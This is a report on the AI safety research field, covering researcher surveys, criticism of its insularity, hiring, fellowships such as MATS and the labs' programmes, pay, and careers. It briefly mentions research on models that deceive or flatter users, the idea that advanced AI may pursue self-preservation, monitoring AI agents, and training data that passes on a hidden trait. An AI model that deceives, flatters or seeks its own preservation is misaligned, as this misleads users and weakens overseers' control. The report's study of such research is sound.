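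The best evidence on where researchers are based and what they trained in comes from observers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a high concentration of researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the field's culture at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that she had found its members came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. She gave no percentages.

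Many of the field's institutions have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. According to Transformer, a small circle of donors connected to the movement pays for much of the field's training, and people move between those donors, the nonprofits and the labs. Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is the largest of these donors. These ties don't show how many researchers are effective altruists, since people can take a job or a grant without sharing the donor's philosophy.

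### What they think of their own field

AE Studio's respondents generally doubted that alignment research was on track to solve the problem and that existing research agendas covered enough of the plausible approaches. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Most did not expect AGI by 2029. These answers are more than two and a half years old, and AI has advanced so much since then that many respondents have probably changed their forecasts.

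The survey also asked respondents to guess the rest of the community's views, and several guesses were far from correct. Respondents expected their colleagues to see alignment and capabilities research as incompatible, but most disagreed. They also overestimated how much others valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much others valued a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate.

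Berg and colleagues conclude that the community misjudges its own views. That may be true, but respondents were guessing the views of the whole community, and their guesses were compared only with the answers of people who completed the survey. If researchers who avoid LessWrong hold different views, some of the guesses could have been more accurate than they appeared.

Respondents considered evaluations and interpretability the most promising research and were least excited about theory. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had partly similar results. The researchers invited 515 specialists, most of whom had written relevant papers, to rate 105 research topics between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 responded.

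Respondents rated two statements about each topic from 1 to 5. The first was that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The second was that spending $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each topic a score out of 25. Six of the ten highest-scoring topics involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Several kinds of work on how models reason internally seemed important to respondents, but too hard for that budget.

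The exact ranking means very little. The top-ranked topic, predicting how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25, the product of an average importance rating of 5 from three people and an average tractability rating of 4.25 from four. Monitoring AI agents came fourth with 19.70, a somewhat more reliable result because nine people rated it. O'Brien and colleagues also asked people to rate only topics they knew well, which may have raised the scores, since researchers tend to think well of the topics they have chosen.

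### Compared with machine-learning researchers in general

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers of every kind. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, and about 5.3% finished it.

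Men made up 81% of this sample, so the gender imbalance in AE Studio's survey is close to that of AI research as a whole. Seventy-one per cent had a doctorate, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The survey was in English only, which probably lowered China's share.

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster. Another 4% named alignment and control. More respondents named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to AI safety's attention to long-term, speculative risks.

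An earlier survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), seems to contradict them. It questioned 2,778 AI researchers, and roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are.

That criticism is reasonable, but the two results are compatible. A person can think that AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% shows that existential risk, which brings many people into alignment research, is the top concern of very few AI researchers, but it doesn't measure how many take that risk seriously. The survey was so large that 3% is still more than 100 people, about as many as answered AE Studio's form.

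Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared the groups directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
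| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Most of them had been through the same Cambridge fellowship, which Field was also affiliated with. The direction of the differences is believable, but their size could easily change with another seven people.

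Academics and industry staff mostly doubted that current methods would lead to AGI (fourth row). This may partly explain the disagreement, since people who doubt it have less reason to fear what an AGI might do. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field puts more weight on unfamiliarity. The least worried respondents knew least about ideas such as "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue shared sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that explaining such concepts should come first. But people who find the risk implausible may have no reason to read about it, so better explanations might not change their minds. Field's summary also understates how many respondents knew of instrumental convergence. It says 21% had heard of it, but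 in the detailed results 37% knew at least a little about it.

### The charge of narrowness

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known academic criticism of the field's culture. Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, existential risk researchers and people who give priority to the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They support this by analysing web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

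Ahmed and colleagues use an imagined computer science student to show how these activities reinforce one another. The student, who worries about the ethics of AI, joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where members discuss how AI will shape humanity's future. Those ideas guide the student's choice of a job at a tech company, and the student spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. In this example, the community recruits the student, supplies the reasons for worrying and provides much of the research.

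The paper analyses the community's practices and writings. In another project, the same team asked people what working on alignment involves day to day. The talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists the two separately.

Ahmed was more pointed in an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Researchers usually disclose when a tobacco company has paid for their work, but Ahmed and colleagues had seen forum users advise each other to play down a project's links with effective altruism. Ahmed also mentioned computer scientists who had accepted money to free them from teaching from the FTX Future Fund, set up by the since-disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The scientists thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the beliefs behind it. This example also partly weakens Ahmed's criticism,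 because researchers who don't know a donor's beliefs are unlikely to have adopted them.

Specialists in language processing also told the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignore the mainstream conferences and "reinvent" existing methods. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join the Alignment Forum, because membership depends on winning the trust of existing members.

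Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie, who is proposing a code of conduct for the field, scored the papers alone. The test is also hard to pass, since a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, and the study has no comparison group to show whether other AI papers would do better.

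People in the field defend its habits mainly by saying they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, said that strangers need vetting, while acquaintances can just be messaged. These are reasons the networks are useful, but they don't address the worry that people who know each other well may share the same mistakes.

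*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found the field more divided than outsiders might think. The interviewer asked the experts to give their own views without deferring to others. When asked about the field's mistakes, some said that it was too insular and relied too much on theoretical argument. In AE Studio's survey, more than 55% wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary, which suggests that many in the field accept at least part of this criticism.

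Part of the dispute concerns what the field is for. One simple definition counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. Under it, studies of biased hiring software would be safety research, and the people Ahmed describes would be one group within a much larger field.

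There is strong evidence of close social ties and shared funding, but much weaker evidence that they have made the research worse, because nobody has compared the error rate of alignment papers with that of papers from a more open field.

### Why employers turn down promising juniors

Personal connections matter just as much in hiring. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of the mentoring programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government bodies. The write-up gives impressions without counts. MATS trains candidates for these employers, so it benefits from the conclusion that fellowships like its own are valuable.

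Technical organisations told Teichman that they lacked senior people to supervise juniors. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. After that, another junior takes time from the others or from the senior's own research, even if there is money for the salary. Employers therefore look for people who can choose their own problems and contribute almost immediately. Few people can do this without first spending years under a good supervisor, so selective hiring also slows the training of future supervisors.

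Some large organisations had enough capacity to take on more people but couldn't get the posts approved, so training more mentors wouldn't help them.

A bad hire does more damage when supervision is scarce, so employers want strong evidence that a candidate can work alone. A paper shows that a project succeeded, but not who had the idea, how often a supervisor rescued the project or how long the candidate spent on a dead end. A former collaborator knows these things. According to MATS, employers learn more from working with a candidate, or hearing from a colleague they trust, than from credentials, interviews or publications.

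The person giving the reference also has to be known for sound judgement. One complaint in the interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant", which makes such letters useless for comparing candidates. An experienced safety researcher who has supervised many fellows, and who admits that some were only average, gives a more useful reference. Relying on such referees makes sense for each employer, but it puts talented people from unconnected universities at a disadvantage and helps preserve the insularity that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

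MATS suggests that mentors fill in a standard evaluation at the end of each fellowship, covering qualities such as independence, speed and judgement. Some employers said that observing a candidate for three months was not enough to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people.

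Employers hiring for governance jobs said that many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works, and that people learn this mainly through placements and internships. Teichman interviewed fewer of these employers, so these findings are less certain.

### Three types of researcher

MATS sorts researchers into three types, which it first used in a 2024 report:

- Iterators take an existing research agenda and run experiments on it quickly.
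- Connectors create new research agendas.
- Amplifiers help other people's research along by managing projects, coordinating organisations or explaining results to policymakers.

Employers in late 2025 mostly wanted iterators. A typical organisation starts with one connector who has an idea, then hires iterators to carry it out. Demand for amplifiers was rising as organisations grew. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years because AI would do more of the everyday experimental work.

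Connectors could become much more valuable with barely any increase in the number of jobs for them, if each organisation needs only one or two. A reader of the report asked what would happen if the predicted jobs never appeared, and whether anyone had checked the forecasts in the 2024 version. MATS had not formally checked them. It thought the three types had held up well but that employers' priorities were shifting.

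### Research jobs and product jobs at the labs

At frontier labs, building safety methods into products is a separate job from researching them. Engineers have to add a new method to a commercial model without making the model less accurate or worse at coding and following instructions. They work in a huge existing codebase while many other people change the same model.

Outsiders can't practise this because they have no access to the labs' production systems. MATS found that labs usually fill these jobs from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems and have years of software industry experience. A fellowship is better preparation for a research post than for these jobs, especially if the fellow has a specific skill such as designing evaluations. MATS proposes that fellows work together on large shared codebases, which would teach some of the missing skills but not the details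 of any one company's systems.

### Is AI taking over junior research work?

Employers told MATS that they expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They expected to want more people with "research taste", the ability to pick a promising question and know when to abandon it. Some lab teams said AI had completely changed how they worked in three years. Senior engineers got more out of AI tools than juniors, because they noticed badly designed code and told the AI how to fix it. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and somebody had to rewrite it later.

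Two experiments from 2026 test the forecast. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents at Anthropic to work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

This is iterator work, and the result supports the employers' forecast. It also suggests the forecast was too narrow, because the agents outperformed the ideas of experienced researchers as well as those of beginners. But researchers already understood the faults well and had a way to measure success, so the agents could try many methods and keep the best. Much of alignment research lacks such a measure, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

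The second experiment, *TASTE* (2026) by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested AI models' judgement by having them choose the better of two safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

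Models did not improve on this test between August and November, though they got much better at other tasks. This fits the employers' view that taste will remain valuable after AI takes over the experiments. However, the test is limited because people often disagree with the labels too (they scored 77%), and because choosing between two finished proposals is only a small part of setting a research agenda.

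Neither experiment measured hiring. Job advertisements show that labs and government institutes already expect applicants to direct AI agents, but this changes the work juniors do and may not reduce their number. If employers cut junior posts, they may worsen the shortage of mentors. People usually learn which experiments are worth running by running many of them, and nobody has shown that supervising AI agents teaches the same judgement.

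### Are founders, managers and operations staff scarce?

The claim that mentors are scarce has the best support, because several kinds of employers described the shortage to the same interviewer and it explains how they hire. But 23 conversations can't show how large the shortage is.

Research managers help researchers plan projects, meet deadlines and solve problems with colleagues. They don't need to be outstanding researchers. The MATS interviews are evidence of growing demand for this sort of work, but MATS groups it with coordination and policy communication, so the interviews don't show a shortage of research managers specifically. A good manager could let each senior researcher supervise more people, though how many more is unknown.

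The case for more founders rests mostly on argument. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives them too little credit. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* claims that many of the people now joining large safety organisations could start, or help to start, new ones that train and recruit others, and would do more good that way. If that is right, the field has many potential founders who are choosing other jobs. Better pay, higher status or less personal risk would then do more than extra training to increase the number of founders.

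Incubators, which help people start organisations, could provide better evidence by reporting whether they have money and places but too few good applicants. None seems to have done so. There are stories of organisations that spent a long time looking for a new leader, but those that found one quickly have no reason to mention it.

The evidence on operations staff, who handle matters such as finance, hiring and events, is also anecdotal. Recruiters describe vacancies that attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable. An accountant or lawyer can come from another industry, but employers want the person who runs a fellowship or manages a growing team to know the field already. They particularly struggle to find senior people with both professional experience and a commitment to the organisation's aims. Since plenty of people want these jobs, the shortage may partly reflect how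 much knowledge of the field employers demand and how little they train people who aren't researchers.

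## How people enter the field and where they go next

Employers like to hire people a trusted colleague has worked with, which is hard on newcomers who know nobody. Many newcomers now deal with this by taking a fellowship, a paid research placement of a few months under an experienced mentor.

A doctorate in machine learning is the slowest way into the field. The student spends years learning to choose problems, graduates with papers, and can often skip fellowships, as Rohin Shah did when he went from Berkeley to DeepMind. Software engineers can already write code for experiments, but most have little research to show an employer. Students and people from unrelated jobs often begin with an introductory course such as BlueDot's. They may then do a part-time project through SPAR, which pairs beginners with mentors, or take ARENA's training in machine-learning engineering before applying for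 a full-time fellowship.

When MATS surveyed its early alumni, 40% of the 72 respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% had a master's and 20% had a doctorate. Anthropic tells applicants for its fellowship that they need neither a doctorate nor experience in machine learning.

### A year with MATS

MATS runs the best-documented fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2026 cohort is a good example of how the process works.

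MATS closed applications on 18 January. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and a language model rejected the 10% who clearly fell below the minimum standard. Of the roughly 2,200 applicants, 569 had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

Spring: Language models scored the remaining applications. For experimental research, the largest track, the formula was:

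Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up 50% of the technical mark, general software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS multiplied the research mark by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the chosen topic, and by 0.60 if the field was distant. An applicant from a distant field with otherwise full marks would therefore score 0.80 out of 1. An engineer with no research experience could score at most 0.50.

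The best applicants then applied to particular mentors, who set work tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First application | 2,203 | 100% |
| Past the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Applications to mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
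| On at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offer of a place | 126 | 5.7% |

Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) recorded 22 hours spent on an unsuccessful application for the previous cohort: four on the general form, 13 on applications to individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, has since shortened its main form to take most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

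From June to August, the fellow works on one project for 12 weeks, with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, and free housing, meals and travel. Some fellows propose a project when they apply, while others agree on one with their mentor afterwards. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, fellows should expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages more often. A research manager also helps. In earlier years, fellows had to write a research proposal and give a five-minute talk, and one fellow complained that this took quite a bit of time away from research.

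From September, about three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension of six to 12 months, which also gives them time to look for work. In a MATS review of a 2024 extension with 36 participants, 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months of the programme and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Three-quarters had published a paper, a forum post or code.

In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS also asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 respondents, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. The answers suggest that fellows benefit about as much from meeting and impressing people as from what they learn.

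### How good is the selection?

MATS used to be much easier to get into. In *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd reports that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who started an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The summer 2026 rate of 5.7% falls between these two figures, and MATS had redesigned the process in the meantime, so the rates don't show whether getting in became harder over that last year. Competition certainly increased, with completed applications rising from 1,454 for summer 2025 to 2,210 a year later, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

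MATS chooses one applicant in 18, but its study *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* suggests that this selection is imprecise. MATS checked how well application data predicted the ratings that mentors later gave to fellows in three cohorts. The data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. (The written summary reports less than 25% for every cohort, which the figures contradict.) Scores on the coding test had little relation to the ratings, or a slightly negative one. MATS concluded that it can hope to spot applicants who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth is largely guesswork.

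The ratings probably make MATS's selection look worse than it is, because only accepted fellows receive them, and those fellows already resemble each other on whatever MATS selected for. Similarly, height predicts little about performance among professional basketball players, although it matters a great deal in the general population. Even so, many people who narrowly missed a place were probably as good as some who got one.

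### What became of MATS fellows

By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows. It said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded a start-up in the field. In August MATS counted 631 alumni and said that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 worked in safety or security. The drop may mean that recent graduates find it harder to get a job, or MATS may have changed how it classifies people's work. It published both figures in recruitment notices that did not explain its method.

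The claim about founders is at least consistent with MATS's statement in the August notice that alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives. Ten per cent of 631 is about 63 people, or roughly two founders per initiative.

MATS gives more detail about the first four cohorts, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It surveyed their alumni in early to mid 2024:

| Current work | Share of respondents |
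| --- | --- |
| Job or internship in alignment or control | 49% |
| Independent alignment research | 29% |
| AI capabilities | 1.4% |

The first two rows add up to 78%, close to the later figure of 80%. However, independent researchers account for 29 of those 78 percentage points, and many of them depend on short grants. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on such grants too stressful.

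The response rate was 46%, so there were about 157 alumni, of whom roughly 85 didn't answer. About 56 respondents were working on alignment, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but people who had left the field had less reason to fill in the form. MATS similarly says that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer its 2025 survey, and it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

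The 1.4% figure for capabilities work represents one person. MATS later learned of two more, who responded too late to be counted, and calculated that including them would raise the share to 4.1%. A second copy of the MATS report describes the three jobs. One person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another worked on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and the third helped safety-boosting start-ups at an incubator. At least two of these jobs could reasonably be classed as either alignment or capabilities work.

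### Repeat fellowships and jobs at the labs

Christopher Clay compiled the widest dataset on fellows, covering 647 participants and alumni of nine programmes. Clay used AI tools to extract career histories from their profiles, then judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety. Clay quickly estimated that about 80% did. Another 4.5%, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs in jobs not explicitly on a safety team.

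The 4.5% figure is a poor measure of capabilities staff, though it might worry a grant-maker because a fellowship funded as safety training could end up supplying capabilities teams. The figure includes anyone whose profile says "member of technical staff" with no team name, some of whom may work on safety, and leaves out people on safety teams whose work also makes products more capable. Clay hadn't written down a definition and describes the numbers as directional.

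The data on repeat fellowships are better because they require less judgement. Clay found that 139 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship.

| Programme | People in the dataset | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI (governance research) | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA (technical and governance research) | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
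| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos (European policy) | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA seems to come early in many careers and MATS late. The figures for later fellowships are probably too low, since the dataset includes people who were still in a programme and hadn't had time to start another. The dataset is also incomplete. Its 218 MATS profiles are fewer than half of the 446 fellows MATS counted a few months later.

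Clay was surprised that over 10% did another fellowship afterwards, and a reader replied that this could be a normal way to change careers. Some people need six months of funding and mentoring rather than three. The data don't show whether people planned a second placement or took it because no job was available.

People who do more than one fellowship also inflate the programmes' combined results. If someone goes through ERA, then MATS, and then joins a lab, both programmes can count that person as a success. Pivotal lists the Anthropic fellowship among the places its 129 alumni have gone, alongside employers such as the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind.

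### The labs' own fellowships

Anthropic planned its first fellowship cohort for March 2025, with six months of full-time research, but the placement now lasts four months. Its January 2026 advertisement offered a stipend of $3,850 a week, and fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. They mostly use public models and other outside tools instead of Anthropic's internal systems, and they aim to publish their results. In one project, fellows showed that a model can pass on a trait, such as a liking for owls, through training data that seems unrelated to it.

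Anthropic has published three hiring figures, and they are easy to confuse:

- Over 40% of the first cohort joined the company full time, according to a repost of an earlier notice by Anthropic.
- Over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts had received a full-time offer by January 2026.
- Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined by the time Anthropic advertised places for January 2027.

The change from 40% to 35% may not mean that Anthropic is less keen to hire fellows. It has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and some recent ones may still be negotiating or finishing a degree. If 35% of 200 fellows had joined, this one programme would have supplied 70 new staff, compared with the 119 full-time safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic in early 2026.

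Such a high rate makes sense if the fellowship is partly a long job trial. Anthropic looks for applicants interested in a full-time job there, and its researchers can watch each fellow work for four months, which gives them the sort of evidence that employers told MATS they wanted. The 35% can't be compared with MATS's 75%, which counts people at any employer in the field.

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot in April. Its Safety Fellowship started on 14 September and runs until 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, mentors from the company, desks at Constellation in Berkeley, and credits for using OpenAI's models, but they have no access to its internal systems. Each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The first fellows haven't finished yet, so there are no results to report.

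### More graduates than new jobs

Between them, all the fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Kidd estimates the whole field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents, two to four times McAleese's 2025 count. If the field grows by 25% a year, a rate similar to the other estimates, it would add 500 to 1,000 posts annually, or one for every two to five graduates.

MATS's success rate almost certainly can't hold for all the 2026 graduates. If 75% of them found work in the field, they would fill 1,500 to 1,900 posts, and the field would have to grow by 38% to 94% in a single year. Most of the people in the MATS record graduated when there were far fewer fellows, and MATS is the programme that employers know best.

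But two to five graduates per new post doesn't mean that half to four-fifths of them will fail to find work in the field. Posts also open when people leave. Some graduates will do a second fellowship, so the total counts them twice. Others are students who meant to go back to their degree, or professionals who will use what they learned in a bank, a ministry or an ordinary software company. Kidd's range is also so wide that the estimate of new posts could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

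Acceptance rates give a poor idea of how many people want these jobs, because one person can send many applications. Many fellowships accept fewer than 5% of applicants, Pivotal accepts around 3%, and some accept fewer than 3%. Clay's *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* points out that fellowships receive more applications each year than there are people working in AI safety. Someone who applied to ten programmes that each accepted 3% would have a 26% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.97¹⁰) if the decisions were independent. In practice, several programmes look for the same strengths, so strong applicants have a better chance than this and weak ones a worse chance.

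A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the applicants are good. Many programmes leave places empty because they can't find enough people who meet their standard, and a shortage of mentors also limits the number of places. Organisers can therefore be right that there are too few qualified applicants, while the people they reject are right that there are too many applicants for the places available.

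Kidd regrets that rejection puts people off the field. He argues that someone rejected by Harvard or Google can try a similar university or company, but AI safety is too small to offer many alternatives. He suggests that many rejected applicants to the field would do best to start a doctorate in computer science or take a regular technology job. That is sensible advice for a 23-year-old programmer, but less useful for someone who wants to work in policy or run an organisation.

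In 2025 Clay knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for non-researchers, and none of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Fellows gain contacts and evidence of commitment, which give them an advantage when they later apply for management or advocacy jobs. The field may therefore fill those jobs with people chosen for a different talent. Clay suggests that someone who just misses a research fellowship might have been outstanding in government.

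Clay illustrated this with two candidates for a senior management post: a former MATS fellow who had become a research manager, and an experienced technology manager with a business degree. An employer who commented on the article would choose the former fellow, arguing that a researcher can learn to manage people on the job, while a manager without technical knowledge would struggle to set priorities for a research team. The argument is convincing for research teams, but much less so for running a campaign or a finance department. MATS has since responded to the demand. For autumn 2026, it added a track for founders and field-builders and another on biosecurity, and moved from two cohorts a year to three.

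### Would they have got there anyway?

No published study shows what fellows would have done without a fellowship. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because a programme that accepts very capable and committed people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. MATS's placement record could have improved simply because the programme became more selective.

In MATS's survey of 72 alumni, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, a figure that includes people who thought this was only possible. Another 10% said that MATS brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who said that Apollo Research almost certainly would not exist without the programme, because the founders got to know one another's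 work there before committing to anything. His account is more convincing than general praise because it explains how the programme made a difference.

A few alumni thought the program had done some harm. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in an ordinary machine-learning job. Another felt out of place in the community and lost interest for a while.

MATS already has the data for a better test. In summer 2026 it offered places to 126 of the 189 people on mentors' lists and waitlisted the other 63. Since ranking near the top is largely guesswork, those just above and just below the cutoff should be fairly similar. MATS could follow both groups for two or three years and compare their careers. Some of the 63 will have got a place later or joined another fellowship, which would make the program's effect look smaller than it is. With so few people, MATS could detect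 only a large effect, so it would need to combine several cohorts.

### Pay and computing

Money is a strong reason to move from a fellowship or university to a lab. The lab salaries below come from job advertisements: OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, *Researcher, Alignment* and *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026). The table converts fellows' stipends to annual rates for comparison, although most fellowships last only a few months.

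| Position | Published pay | Annual rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, agent safety researcher | $380,000–$500,000 plus shares | same |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher or engineer | $350,000–$500,000 | same |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | $295,000–$500,000 plus shares | same |
| OpenAI, alignment programme manager | $162,000–$240,000 plus shares | same |
| Anthropic fellow | $3,850 a week | about $200,000 |
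| UK AI Security Institute, most offers | £65,000–£145,000 | same |
| MATS extension | $7,680 a month | about $92,000 |
| MATS fellow, winter 2027 | $6,400 a month plus housing and meals | about $77,000 |
| CBAI fellow | $8,000 for ten weeks plus housing | about $42,000 |

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) runs its fellowship next to Harvard, where housing is expensive, and houses its fellows for free. US doctoral stipends are usually well below the MATS extension rate.

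A researcher who goes from a MATS extension to OpenAI's alignment team at least triples their income, excluding shares. Even Anthropic's fellows are paid more than twice as much as people on the MATS extension. Lab researchers who want to leave for a nonprofit or the British government face a similarly large pay cut, and may also have to give up shares. Managers earn much less than researchers at OpenAI, which makes it harder to persuade good researchers to become research managers.

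Pay may matter less to people at the start of their careers. In the survey of early alumni, 30% said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. However, the survey covered only people who had taken part, so it excluded those who couldn't afford to.

The gap in computing resources between fellows and lab staff is narrowing. MATS gave each summer 2026 fellow $12,000 for computing over the whole programme. In winter 2027 it will give technical fellows up to $16,000 a month, or about $44,000 over 12 weeks. The monthly maximum is slightly more than Anthropic gives its fellows. This budget pays for many experiments on small models or heavy use of a commercial one, but not for training models near the frontier. It also cannot buy the access to unreleased models that lab staff have.

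### Moving between universities, labs and nonprofits

Some fellows leave university for a lab before finishing their degrees. One early MATS alumnus planned to pause a doctorate and join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, citing direct influence on safety work, experience with frontier models, and savings.

Others return to university. Another alumnus went back to Imperial College London to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project, and Pivotal's alumni have started doctorates at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL in Switzerland and the Max Planck institutes in Germany. Those who return don't always work on alignment there. One MATS alumnus was working as a postdoctoral researcher on other subjects and thinking about alignment in the evenings.

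Nonprofits recruit from both universities and labs. Kidd recounts on the podcast Into AI Safety that he went almost directly from a physics doctorate in Australia to co-leading MATS. According to Longterm Wiki, Thomas Larsen attended MATS twice, continued his research at MIRI, and then left research to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Jacob Hilton left a research job at OpenAI to join the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that works on theory. The best-known people to leave labs, though, led teams, and their moves often affected a whole research agenda.

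Some people hold two posts at once, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh does at Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind, and lab researchers regularly mentor fellows at nonprofits. These arrangements let people share ideas and contacts without changing jobs, so a count of job moves would miss these exchanges.

In August 2026 MATS announced a residency for experienced researchers who want to change direction. It will take up to 30 people a year for six to 24 months. Residents can be professors on sabbatical, recent doctoral graduates who don't want an ordinary postdoc, or industry researchers from neighbouring fields. MATS also invites alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". Engineers and policy specialists without an academic career can apply for a two-year staff post. The first residents start in early 2027.

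## Who pays for alignment research

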